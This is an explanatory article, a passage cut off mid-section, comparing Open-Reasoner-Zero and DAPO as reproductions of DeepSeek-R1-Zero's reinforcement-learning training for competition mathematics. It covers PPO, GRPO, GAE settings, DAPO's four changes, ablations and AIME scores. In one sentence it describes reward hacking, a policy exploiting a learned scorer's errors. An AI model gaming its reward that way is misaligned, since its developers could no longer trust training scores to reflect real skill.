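# Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO: two open reproductions of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training curves

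## What the two projects set out to reproduce

Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO are open-source projects from early 2025 that used reinforcement learning to teach a language model to solve competition mathematics. In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kinds of attempt that scored well. Both teams tried to reproduce a result that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025 for its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

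### DeepSeek's result

Developers of reasoning models usually began with a base model, a language model trained on large amounts of text but not tuned to follow instructions or to reason. They fine-tuned it on worked solutions before applying reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped the worked solutions and applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model, with rewards based on automatic checks of its answers. Other groups soon copied this approach, called R1-Zero-style training, on smaller models.

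Their main test was AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition, all with integer answers. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% over the run, and reached 86.7% when the model answered each problem 64 times and only its most common answer counted. In a later, expanded version of the paper, the single-answer figure for R1-Zero is 77.9%. Responses also grew from hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) to thousands, although the training did not reward length itself. Guo and colleagues interpreted this growth as the model learning to use more computation on a problem. To see what the longer responses contained, they counted words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found that the total rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training and became frequent only after step 8,000.

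The rewards came from two rules. One checked the final answer against a reference, or ran submitted code on test cases, and the other checked that the model had put its reasoning between designated tags. The team avoided using a neural network to score outputs because, in long runs, a policy tends to exploit the network's scoring errors, which is called reward hacking.

In early development, this training did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of a 7-billion-parameter and a 16-billion-parameter base model. Their responses grew longer but also repetitive, so rising length does not always mean that a model is improving. Substantial gains appeared at 32 billion parameters and above, although Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, did reach 22.3%.

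DeepSeek released the weights of R1-Zero, so anyone with enough hardware could run the model. The January paper also gave the training objective and the reward rules. Reproducing the training was still harder than running the model because DeepSeek did not release the training data or configurations, as Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) note in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, their survey of the many replication attempts that followed.

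### One training step

The policy is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training begins with a rollout, in which the current policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch. A program then extracts the final answers, checks them and assigns rewards. The training code uses the rewards to compute advantages, which measure how much better each response or token did than expected. A gradient update then changes the policy's weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. The training code may make one or many gradient updates from a single rollout.

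Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general-purpose algorithm from 2017, limits how far these updates can go. It maximizes

$$
J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t\,\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right],
\qquad
\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(x_t\mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(x_t\mid c_t)}
$$

Here θ denotes the policy's weights, π_θ is the policy with those weights, and π_old is the policy that generated the responses. The token at position t is x_t, and c_t is its context, which consists of the prompt and the response tokens before it. The ratio ρ_t measures how much more or less probable the token is under π_θ than under π_old. Â_t is the token's advantage, ε sets the clipping range, and 𝔼 denotes an average over prompts and sampled tokens. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer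 end of that range.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.30. If the advantage is positive, raising the probability increases the objective only until the probability reaches 0.36, and if the advantage is negative, lowering it increases the objective only until it reaches 0.24. On the first update after a rollout, the old and new policies are identical, so every ratio equals 1 and the clip has no effect. It can have an effect from the second update on the same rollout, because by then the policy differs from the one that generated the responses.

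PPO usually gets its advantages from a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward of a partly written response. Training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and the actual reward. In the simplest setting, if the critic predicts 0.3 at some point and the response is correct and earns a reward of 1, the token written there receives an advantage of 0.7. The general method, Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE), has two adjustable parameters, λ and γ. The critic is typically as large as the policy, so it requires a lot of extra memory and compute. Guo and colleagues also considered its task inherently hard when the only reward arrives at the end.

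They therefore used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G responses, with rewards r₁ to r_G, and response i receives the advantage

$$
A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}
$$

where mean is the group's average reward and std its standard deviation. Take 16 responses to one problem, 4 of them correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each correct response gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Had only one response been correct, its advantage would have been about +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. Rewards of 1 and −1 would give exactly the same advantages, because the formula removes both the offset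 and the scale.

This simple method assigns credit coarsely. Every token in a response shares one advantage, including the useful steps in a failed solution and the pointless ones in a successful one. When all 16 responses are right, or all are wrong, their advantages are all zero and the prompt provides no learning signal, a problem that DAPO addresses directly.

DeepSeek's version of GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and subtracts a KL penalty, a term that discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model. For a response o to prompt q, the penalty is β times

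$$
\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o\mid q)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o\mid q)}-1
$$

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The expression is zero when the two models give the response the same probability and positive otherwise; if the policy has doubled the probability, it comes to about 0.19. Developers adopted such penalties for models that learn from human preferences, where straying far from the starting point is a sign of trouble. A base model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to stray, and both reproductions dropped the term.

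Exploration also depends on entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are. Entropy is 0.69 when the policy splits its probability evenly between two tokens and 0.06 when it puts 99% on one of them. If entropy falls too low, the 16 responses to a prompt become near copies of one another, and comparing them provides little training signal. Very high entropy tends to go with gibberish and repetition.

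### The run on Qwen2.5-32B

Few groups could afford to train a 671-billion-parameter model. Both projects compared their results with a side experiment in DeepSeek's paper, which used Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model with public weights from Alibaba's Qwen team. DeepSeek trained it on mathematics, code and STEM questions for over 10,000 steps. The resulting model is usually called DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, though the expanded paper lists it as Qwen2.5-32B-Zero. It scored 47.0 on AIME 2024; 91.6 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems; and 55.0 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

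DeepSeek ran the experiment to find out whether a smaller model could learn as well through reinforcement learning as it could from R1's own solutions. The model trained with reinforcement learning did worse than the same Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's solutions, which scored 72.6 on AIME 2024. Guo and colleagues concluded that this kind of imitation, called distillation, was more economical. Because the baseline for the reproductions is the model trained with reinforcement learning, a reproduction can beat it and still score below the distilled model.

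In January the run had little more than its scores, its subject areas and a rough step count attached to it. An appendix to the expanded paper later supplied most of the settings:

| Setting | DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| KL coefficient (β) | 0.001 |
| Sampling temperature | 1 |
| Responses per question | 16 |
| Maximum response length | 32,768 tokens |
| Batch per training step | 32 questions, 512 responses |
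| Responses per rollout | 8,192, in 16 mini-batches |
| Passes over each rollout | 1 |
| Reference model | replaced by the current policy every 400 steps |

Since 8,192 divided by 16 is 512, a "training step" here appears to be one gradient update, with 16 updates per rollout. If so, 10,000 steps are 625 rollouts and about 5.1 million sampled responses. The KL penalty is also weaker than it looks, because it held the policy close to a recent version of itself rather than to the original Qwen model (last row of the table).

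The appendix paragraph on this run omits the clipping range ε, the optimizer, the warm-up schedule and the exact number of steps. The missing clipping range is significant, since DeepSeek credits Zhibin Gou in the paper's contributor notes with proposing "a large PPO clipping strategy" that improved GRPO's performance. DeepSeek describes the training questions only by subject area. It published curves of accuracy and response length for R1-Zero but only final scores for the Qwen run, so a reproduction of the Qwen run can be compared with the original only on final scores.

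### Reading the curves

Reports on this kind of training rely on three curves. One is the training reward, which is the average reward in each rollout on the problems the model is learning from. Its scale depends on the reward rule. If half the answers are right, the average is 0.5 in Open-Reasoner-Zero, which awards 1 or 0, but 0 before any other penalty in DAPO, which awards 1 or −1. A rising reward shows little more than that the policy is fitting its training set. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *DAPO* that final training reward often had little correlation with accuracy on held-out problems, which they took as a sign of overfitting.

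Test accuracy is the more informative curve, but it is noisy. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Researchers therefore sample several answers per problem and average their scores, writing avg@16 or avg@32 for 16 or 32 samples. DeepSeek used 16 samples per problem for its R1-Zero curve and 64 for final scores. With 16 samples, or 480 graded answers, random sampling alone can give a standard error of up to about 2.3 points; with 64, it is at most 1.1. A gap of a point or two between models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

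Response length, the third curve, has to be interpreted alongside the other two. Growth can mean that the policy has begun either to check its work and try alternatives or to repeat itself until it hits the length limit. Length also doesn't have to rise steadily in a healthy run. Yu and colleagues saw it stagnate or fall for long stretches, and they monitored it together with validation accuracy to judge whether an experiment was going wrong.

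All three curves are usually plotted against "steps", which can mean rollouts or gradient updates. The two counts are the same in Open-Reasoner-Zero, where each rollout feeds one policy update. DAPO makes 16 updates per rollout and plots updates in its headline figure. Comparing step counts therefore requires converting them to the same unit first. Even then, equal counts can represent different amounts of work, because the number and length of responses per step vary.

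### The two teams

Open-Reasoner-Zero came from StepFun, a Chinese AI company, and Tsinghua University. Its code was public by mid-March 2025, when the DAPO team cited the repository. The paper followed and was revised in July. With *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) released their source code, parameter settings, training data and model weights, for models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

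DAPO, dated March 17, 2025, came from ByteDance's Seed research group and Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, with a contributor from the University of Hong Kong. The team published its training code, built on the open-source framework verl, and a dataset of about 17,000 mathematics problems. The paper does not list model weights among the releases, but Hu and colleagues later tested a released DAPO model, so the weights became available.

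Both teams started from Qwen2.5-32B and compared their results with DeepSeek's score of 47.0 on AIME 2024, but they reached different conclusions about what was needed to match it. Yu and colleagues first tried plain GRPO and scored only 30. Other groups had run into similar trouble, and Yu and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had omitted critical details from its paper. Hu and colleagues concluded that standard PPO with a critic, a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty was enough.

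## Open-Reasoner-Zero: the case that plain PPO is enough

Hu and colleagues attached two conditions to their claim for plain PPO: the right values for GAE's two parameters, and a large training set.

### The recipe

Open-Reasoner-Zero gives a reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise, without the format reward that DeepSeek used. The prompt includes an instruction to put the answer between designated tags, and the checking program reads only the text between them, so a response without the tags gets a reward of 0. This was enough for both the 7B and 32B models (7 and 32 billion parameters) to learn the format quickly.

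The team also left out the KL penalty, so it didn't need to keep a reference model in memory or tune the penalty's strength. It left out the entropy bonus as well. Some developers add this term to keep the policy's choices spread out.

Each rollout consists of 64 responses to each of 128 prompts, or 8,192 in total. The policy then receives one gradient update and the critic receives 12, at five times the policy's learning rate. The critic starts from the same Qwen base model, with a new, randomly initialized output layer. The clipping range is 0.2, but clipping never takes effect because the policy is updated only once per rollout, so PPO reduces to a basic policy-gradient update with advantages from a critic.

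According to the model card from Hu and colleagues, the training data contained 129,000 problems. The original set had 57,000, and the team later added 72,000, mostly from the public collection OpenR1-Math-220k. The original set drew on sources such as MATH and AIME papers up to 2023, which leaves out the AIME 2024 test. The team also added synthetic logic puzzles and other reasoning tasks, removed proofs and other problems that a program cannot easily check, and used a language model to filter out problems that were far too easy or too hard.

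The 32B model trained for 1,100 steps. Hu and colleagues then selected 13,000 problems that it had answered correctly fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts, and trained it on these for another 100 steps while lowering the learning rate. This last stage raised its AIME 2024 score from about 41% to 48%. The main run ended below DeepSeek's 47.0%, so matching that score depended on the extra stage as well as on PPO.

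### Why λ and γ are set to 1

GAE builds a token's advantage from the changes in the critic's prediction. Write V(c_t) for the reward the critic predicts from context c_t, r_t for the reward received at position t, and T for the number of tokens in the response. The error in one prediction, judged by the next, is

$$
\delta_t = r_t+\gamma V(c_{t+1})-V(c_t)
$$

and the advantage is a weighted sum of this error and all later ones:

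$$
\hat A_t=\sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1}(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}
$$

The only reward, R, arrives with the last token, and the critic's prediction after that token is zero by definition. With λ = γ = 1 all the weights equal 1, each intermediate prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the sum collapses to

$$
\hat A_t = R - V(c_t)
$$

For example, suppose the critic predicts 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 before the three tokens of a correct response. The errors are 0.2, −0.3 and 0.8, which add up to 0.7, or 1 − 0.3. The critic's training target also simplifies to R, so the critic learns directly from final results.

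With λ below 1, the final reward's weight shrinks by a factor of λ for every token between it and the token being scored. PPO implementations commonly use λ = 0.95, which makes the weight 100 tokens back 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. A reasoning response can run to thousands of tokens, so its early tokens receive almost no information from the final answer. Their advantages depend on how the critic's predictions change over the next few dozen tokens, which is useful only if the critic is accurate. The critic's training target has the same problem, because it consists mostly of the critic's later predictions.

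Lower values of λ reduce noise. With λ = 1, every token's advantage includes all the randomness in the rest of the response, but Hu and colleagues expected the large volume of data to average this noise out. They kept γ at 1 because a lower γ makes distant rewards worth less, which encourages the model to stop early.

### Curves and final scores

Training reward and response length rose at all four model sizes the team trained. The 32B model's response length fluctuated while its reward kept climbing. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the team also pointed to a jump near step 680 of the 7B run, where reward and length both began to rise faster. A single jump in one run is weak evidence that the model gained a new skill at that point.

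| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 31.0 | 12.1 |
| 1.5B | 3.5 | 1.0 | 58.0 | 16.8 |
| 7B | 17.9 | 15.6 | 81.4 | 36.6 |
| 32B | 48.1 | 36.0 | 92.2 | 55.5 |

Hu and colleagues call their 32B results superior to those of DeepSeek's run on the same base model. The margins are 1.1 points on AIME 2024, 0.6 on MATH-500 and 0.5 on GPQA Diamond, so it is safer to call the results equal. The two smallest models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on GPQA's four-option questions, and any useful skill they gained was in easier mathematics.

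The 32B model also improved outside its training subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning across many fields, it scored 74.4, compared with 55.1 for the base model and 69.2 for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. In the NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper, Hu and colleagues add that the recipe worked in other training domains and on other model families without changes to the algorithm.

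To study what the longer responses contained, the team searched for five markers of reflection, such as "wait" and "recheck". Throughout training, correct responses with at least one marker were longer than the average response. This is weak evidence that reflection accounts for the added length, because a longer text is more likely to contain any given word.

### The ablations

The team tested its main choices by changing one at a time:

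| Comparison | Model | Steps shown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 or 0.95 | not stated | 200 | With 0.95, reward rose much more slowly and response length collapsed |
| No KL term, KL in the loss, or KL in the reward | 7B | 200 | Both KL versions learned more slowly |
| 57,000 problems or MATH's 7,500 | not stated | 600 | Reward and length levelled off early on the smaller set |
| English data, or English and Chinese | not stated | 100 | English alone was more stable and scored better |
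| PPO or GRPO | 7B | 400 | GRPO broke down near step 240 |

These runs are short compared with the 1,200-step 32B run, and none is identified as a 32B run. In the λ and KL comparisons, responses were still about a thousand tokens long or shorter. The λ finding is nevertheless convincing because, by the arithmetic, longer responses would make the problem worse. The KL finding is less secure because a penalty that slows the first 200 steps could still help stabilize a longer run.

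Hu and colleagues used the same λ for the policy's advantages and the critic's targets, so their comparison of λ values cannot show whether setting λ to 0.95 damaged the advantages or the targets.

The comparison between PPO and GRPO bears most directly on the dispute with DAPO. GRPO's reward suddenly became unstable around step 240, and soon nearly every response repeated itself until it hit the length limit. PPO remained stable in the same setting. Hu and colleagues add that other groups had reported similar failures with plain GRPO.

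GRPO does not always fail this way. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) compares the two algorithms on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, using a 3B Qwen model. After 250 steps, the combined score for accuracy and format was 0.567 with PPO and 0.575 with GRPO. This shows that GRPO can match PPO on a small problem, but Countdown is much easier and needs far less text, so the result does not refute the breakdown at 7B.

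### Does the critic penalize repetition?

Hu and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its critic. In their account, the critic assigns a low value to repetitive text, so PPO discourages repetition, whereas GRPO cannot distinguish a repetitive passage from the rest of a response.

Some evidence supports the first step. In project notes from February 2025, Hu, Han and colleagues (2025) coloured each token of a bad, repetitive response by the critic's prediction and took the pattern as a sign that the critic had learned to assign credit. In a similar case in the later paper, the model worked out the answer to a card problem, 1352/51, and then repeated the fraction until the response ended. The critic gave the repetitive part lower values than the coherent part, which is sensible because a model stuck in a loop is unlikely to go on to submit its answer.

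The second step does not follow from the team's formula. The advantage is R − V(c_t), so for a fixed reward, a lower value produces a higher advantage. Suppose the critic predicts 0.6 just before a loop begins and 0.1 inside it. If the response fails, tokens just before the loop get an advantage of −0.6 and tokens inside it get −0.1. If the response succeeds, they get +0.4 and +0.9. In both cases, the lower prediction gives the repetitive tokens a higher advantage.

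A low value can penalize the start of a loop when λ is small. At λ = 0, the token that lowers the prediction from 0.6 to 0.1 receives an advantage of −0.5. At λ = 1, later terms in the sum cancel that drop. PPO can still learn to avoid loops from the final rewards, because responses that enter a loop fail more often than the critic predicted before the loop began.

Hu and colleagues also examined every token after the first notable repetition in each response during the 7B run. They compared the average advantage that PPO gave these tokens with the average that GRPO would have given them. PPO's average was lower in most iterations.

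This measurement can be correct even if the explanation is wrong. In a failed response, PPO's advantage before normalization is minus the critic's prediction. A stronger penalty therefore implies a higher prediction, which is the opposite of the team's account. Normalization could also produce the gap. The team rescaled PPO's advantages across the whole batch, while GRPO rescales them within each prompt's group. If loops occur mainly on very hard problems, GRPO barely penalizes them. When 1 of 64 responses is correct, each failure gets an advantage of about −0.13, and when none are correct, each gets 0.

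GRPO's scaling also affects rare successes. The one correct response in that group of 64 receives about +7.9 on every token, including any repetitive ones. This could destabilize training with or without a critic. A GRPO run with batch-wide scaling would help separate the two explanations, but Hu and colleagues did not report one.

Later findings about critics are mixed. In *SPPO* (2026), a PPO critic distinguished correct from incorrect responses only near their end. *TPPO* (2026) includes examples in which the critic's estimate of the chance of success rose after a reasoning step, although sampled continuations indicated that the chance had fallen, or the reverse. But Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, found that learned critics made training more stable. None of these results comes from Open-Reasoner-Zero's own critics, which the team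 has released. Together they suggest that a critic can be a useful baseline even if it doesn't evaluate individual tokens as precisely as Hu and colleagues describe.

### ByteDance's failed PPO runs

Two papers from ByteDance Seed, which share some authors with DAPO, reported that ordinary PPO fails on long reasoning. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on a few dozen examples of the desired format, then trained it with standard PPO. Its responses became much shorter, and its AIME accuracy ended at 5.6%.

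They traced the failure to two common defaults: setting λ to 0.95 and starting the critic from a reward model, a network trained to score complete responses. A reward model tends to give unfinished text low scores, so its predictions rise as a response proceeds. Early tokens then receive advantages that are too high, later tokens receive relatively lower ones, and the policy learns to write shorter responses.

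Their corrected method, VC-PPO, first trains the critic alone on responses from a fixed policy, a step called value pretraining. It then uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 on AIME 2024, against 38.9 for GRPO.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) extended the method and reached 60.4. One of its additions sets the policy's λ to 1 − 1/(0.05l), where l is the length of the response. For 8,000 tokens, λ is 0.9975, so the final reward keeps 78% of its weight 100 tokens before the end. VAPO also uses DAPO's changes to clipping and token weighting.

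The settings explain much of the apparent conflict with Open-Reasoner-Zero:

| Run on Qwen2.5-32B | Critic at the start | Critic's λ | Policy's λ | AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | base model, new output layer | 1 | 1 | 48.1 |
| Yuan and colleagues, standard PPO | reward model | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| Yuan and colleagues, λ = 1 throughout | pretrained | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |
| Yuan and colleagues, VC-PPO | pretrained | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
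| VAPO's standard PPO | reward model | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | reward model | 1 | set by length | 11 |
| VAPO | pretrained | 1 | set by length | 60.4 |

The scores from Yuan and colleagues in the table come from runs with an 8,000-token limit. Both failed PPO baselines used λ = 0.95 and a critic taken from a reward model, and their failure shows that those defaults are unsuitable for long reasoning. Open-Reasoner-Zero used neither, so the baselines do not test Hu and colleagues' recipe.

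VAPO without value pretraining is more informative, because it collapsed even with the critic's λ at 1. A good λ is evidently not enough when the critic starts from a reward model. Open-Reasoner-Zero's critic started from a base model and needed no pretraining. Liu and colleagues likewise found that a 0.6B critic started from a base model could usefully guide an 8B policy without warm-up, though it did worse than a full-sized critic. PPO therefore seems to need value pretraining only when the critic is badly initialized.

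ByteDance's and Open-Reasoner-Zero's results still conflict on the best λ for the policy. Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance scored 29.4 with a pretrained critic and λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic, the closest ByteDance came to Open-Reasoner-Zero's settings. Lowering the policy's λ to 0.95 while keeping the critic's at 1 raised the score to 41.3, and their GRPO run under the same token limit scored 35.8. This suggests that the harm from λ = 0.95 in Hu and colleagues' ablation came mainly through the critic's targets.

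Batch size may explain why λ = 1 still worked for Open-Reasoner-Zero. Each of its policy updates averages over 8,192 responses, which reduces the noise from a high λ, whereas VAPO's PPO baseline used mini-batches of 512. This explanation is untested, because Yuan and colleagues do not give their batch size and their data also differed. Open-Reasoner-Zero might still have learned faster with a slightly lower λ for the policy alone.

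Yue and colleagues dismissed Open-Reasoner-Zero as only matching methods that have no critic. Hu and colleagues replied that VAPO reaches only about 60% of Open-Reasoner-Zero's score after the same number of iterations, and that their simpler design avoids the difficulties others had in training a critic. The iteration comparison is weak evidence, because VAPO's published curve counts gradient updates on much smaller batches. The simplicity argument is stronger. Although VAPO's final score is 12 points higher, Open-Reasoner-Zero reached 48.1 without pretraining its critic, adjusting λ to response length or changing PPO's clipping rule.

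## DAPO: the case for four changes to GRPO

Yu and colleagues developed DAPO after plain GRPO brought Qwen2.5-32B to only 30% on AIME 2024, far below DeepSeek's 47%. Entropy fell quickly during training, and the responses to some prompts became nearly identical. The team saw the same collapse with plain PPO. They attributed the low score to this collapse, unstable training, and misleading rewards for responses that hit the length limit.

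### Objective, settings and data

DAPO maximizes

$$
J_{\text{DAPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t}\min\left(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\right)\right],
\qquad
N=|o_1|+\dots+|o_G|
$$

$$
\text{subject to}\quad 0<\text{number of correct responses}<G
$$

The responses to one prompt are o₁ to o_G, |o_i| is the length of response i in tokens, and N is the total number of tokens in the group. The sum covers every token of every response, ρ_{i,t} is the probability ratio for token t of response i, and A_i is the GRPO advantage of response i. Three of the changes appear in the formula. Clip-higher gives the clipping range separate lower and upper limits, token-level loss divides by N, and dynamic sampling adds the condition on the second line. The fourth, a penalty for overlong responses, changes the rewards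 that determine A_i.

DAPO samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts per rollout, or 8,192 in total, and makes 16 gradient updates on them. DeepSeek's Qwen run used the same numbers. DAPO's learning rate warms up over the first 20 rollouts to 10⁻⁶, half of DeepSeek's.

The training set, DAPO-Math-17K, contains about 17,000 problems from the web and official competition sites. All have integer answers, which a program can check easily. Where the original answer was not an integer, a language model rewrote the question. For example, one problem was to find the smallest x that satisfies x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0. The rewritten problem is to find k + m + n, given that the original answer has the form k − m√n. The new answer is 19.

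*DAPO* gives the original answer to this problem as 11 − 2√6, which is wrong. The equation describes a circle with centre (11, 8) and radius 6√2, so the smallest x is 11 − 6√2. The integers in both expressions add up to 19, so the label is still correct, but a model that made the same mistake would receive the full reward.

### Clip-higher

Ordinary clipping stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond a fixed multiple of its old value. With ε = 0.2, the limit for a token at 0.01 is 0.012. For a token at 0.9 it is 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping doesn't limit the increase. Yu and colleagues argued that this rule favours tokens the policy already prefers and so reduces entropy. In support, they found that the tokens hitting the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

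Clip-higher sets ε_high to 0.28, which lets the token at 0.01 rise to 0.0128. If a token reached its ceiling in every rollout, its probability would rise from 0.01 to above 0.5 in 16 rollouts instead of 22. The team kept ε_low at 0.2 because a looser lower limit would let updates push unlikely tokens towards zero and narrow the range of responses again.

### Dynamic sampling

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses that are all correct or all incorrect. If the policy solves a problem 95% of the time, about 44% of its 16-response groups (0.95¹⁶) will be all correct. Such groups become more common as the policy improves, so fewer prompts contribute to each update, making it smaller and noisier.

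DAPO discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and samples more prompts until it has 512 with mixed results. Filtering does not change the advantages in the remaining groups, so the average update should point in roughly the same direction as before, with less noise, much as if the batch were larger.

Dynamic sampling requires generating extra responses. In the example configuration in verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for the team's released code, the program generates responses to 1,536 prompts at a time and keeps those for 512, so it generates at least 24,576 responses for every 8,192 used in training. Yu and colleagues found that total training time hardly changed, because the longest responses determine how long generation takes and the model needed fewer steps. However, the discarded responses still use computing power, and the step count doesn't include them.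 According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), runs with dynamic sampling may need, for example, five sampling steps for each reported learning step.

### Token-level loss

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response, then over the responses. Suppose a group has one response of 100 tokens and one of 10,000. Each response has half the total weight, so a token in the short one has a weight of 1/200 and a token in the long one has a weight of 1/20,000. DAPO gives every token the same weight, 1/10,100, so the long response has 99% of the total.

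Yu and colleagues made this change because GRPO's averaging weakens the signal from long responses. The policy learns less than it could from good long solutions, and the loss penalizes long stretches of gibberish or repetition too little. In their runs, GRPO's averaging led to unhealthy growth in entropy and response length.

The published formula and the released code average the loss over different sets of tokens. The formula divides by the number of tokens in one prompt's group, so every prompt has equal weight. The code in verl averages over all tokens in a mini-batch, which gives more weight to prompts with long responses. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, warns that "token-level loss" means different things in different papers and libraries.

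In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B model in separate runs that gave equal weight to each response, each prompt or each token in the batch. They fitted a curve to each run to estimate the accuracy it would approach with unlimited compute. Equal weight for each prompt, as in DAPO's formula, gave the highest estimate.

### The penalty for overlong responses

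Training code has to cut off responses at some maximum length, and it usually marks the unfinished ones as wrong. This can punish sound reasoning just for being long. The team first tried overlong filtering, which excludes cut-off responses from the update. It then added a penalty that grows gradually with length:

$$
R_{\text{length}}=
\begin{cases}
0, & |o|\le 16{,}384\\[2pt]
\dfrac{16{,}384-|o|}{4{,}096}, & 16{,}384<|o|\le 20{,}480\\[2pt]
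-1, & |o|>20{,}480
\end{cases}
$$

A response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the penalty zone and loses 0.5. Its total reward is 0.5 if it is correct and −1.5 if it is wrong.

The length penalty also interacts with dynamic sampling. Suppose all 16 responses to a prompt are correct and one of them loses 0.5 for its length. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so that response would get an advantage of −3.87, and a much smaller penalty would produce the same advantage. DAPO avoids this by discarding the whole group, because it filters groups by correctness rather than total reward.

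### DAPO's training curves

AIME accuracy rose from near 0 to 50%, and the team reports that this took half as many steps as DeepSeek's run. Response length also grew, though unevenly. Training reward rose steadily in most of the team's experiments regardless of settings, so it is not very useful for choosing between recipes.

With clip-higher, entropy no longer collapsed, and Yu and colleagues concluded that a slow rise in entropy helps performance. But the later *VAPO* run still scored 60 even though its entropy fell below DAPO's late in training, so avoiding a collapse seems to matter more than keeping entropy rising.

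The team also reports that the model hardly ever checked its own work early in training but clearly did so later. In one example, the model interrupts a geometry solution to reconsider an angle between two planes. The team gives selected examples but no count of how often this happened over the run.

### The ablation and the later runs

Yu and colleagues measured the changes by adding them one at a time. The team later ran three of the configurations again with the code in verl:

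| Configuration | AIME 2024, paper | AIME 2024, later runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | not run |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | not run |
| + clip-higher | 38 | not run |
| + overlong penalty | 41 | 44 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | 50 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 | 52 |

Most of the paper's experiments, including the later runs and the best one, leave out overlong filtering because the team found that it overlapped with the penalty. The table therefore isn't strictly cumulative, since its final score of 50 comes from a run without the filtering added in the second row.

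In the paper, dynamic sampling contributes 8 of the 20 points gained. In the later runs it contributes 2, mainly because the version without it improved from 42 to 50. The later runs with and without dynamic sampling used the same hardware and software, so the comparison is fairly clean. The gain from token-level loss rose from 1 point to 6, but the later run without it, which scored 44, used different GPUs and older software. verl lists a speed setting that may lower accuracy for unknown reasons, so part of the 6 points could come from the difference in setup.

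The overall improvement from 30 to about 50 is too large to be noise, and the full recipe reached that level twice. The contribution of each change is much less certain. With 32 answers per problem, random sampling alone can give the difference between two scores a standard error of up to 2.3 points, which is larger than some of the gains in the table.

The measured gains also depend on the order in which the changes were added. If two changes solve the same problem, the gain is credited to the one added first. Dynamic sampling was added last, so its gain measures only what it contributed on top of everything else.

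*VAPO*, which presents ByteDance's PPO recipe for the same base model, removed one change at a time from the full recipe. The score fell from 60 to 46 without clip-higher and to 53 without token-level loss. Clip-higher therefore added 14 points there, compared with 2 in DAPO's table. Three repeats of the full VAPO recipe all peaked at 60 or 61, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. How much each change helps seems to depend heavily on the rest of the recipe.

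### Outside tests of the separate changes

Other groups have tested DAPO's changes, mostly on much smaller models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, ran one of the broadest comparisons. They trained base and "aligned" (already tuned to follow instructions) versions of the 4B and 8B Qwen3 models and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks.

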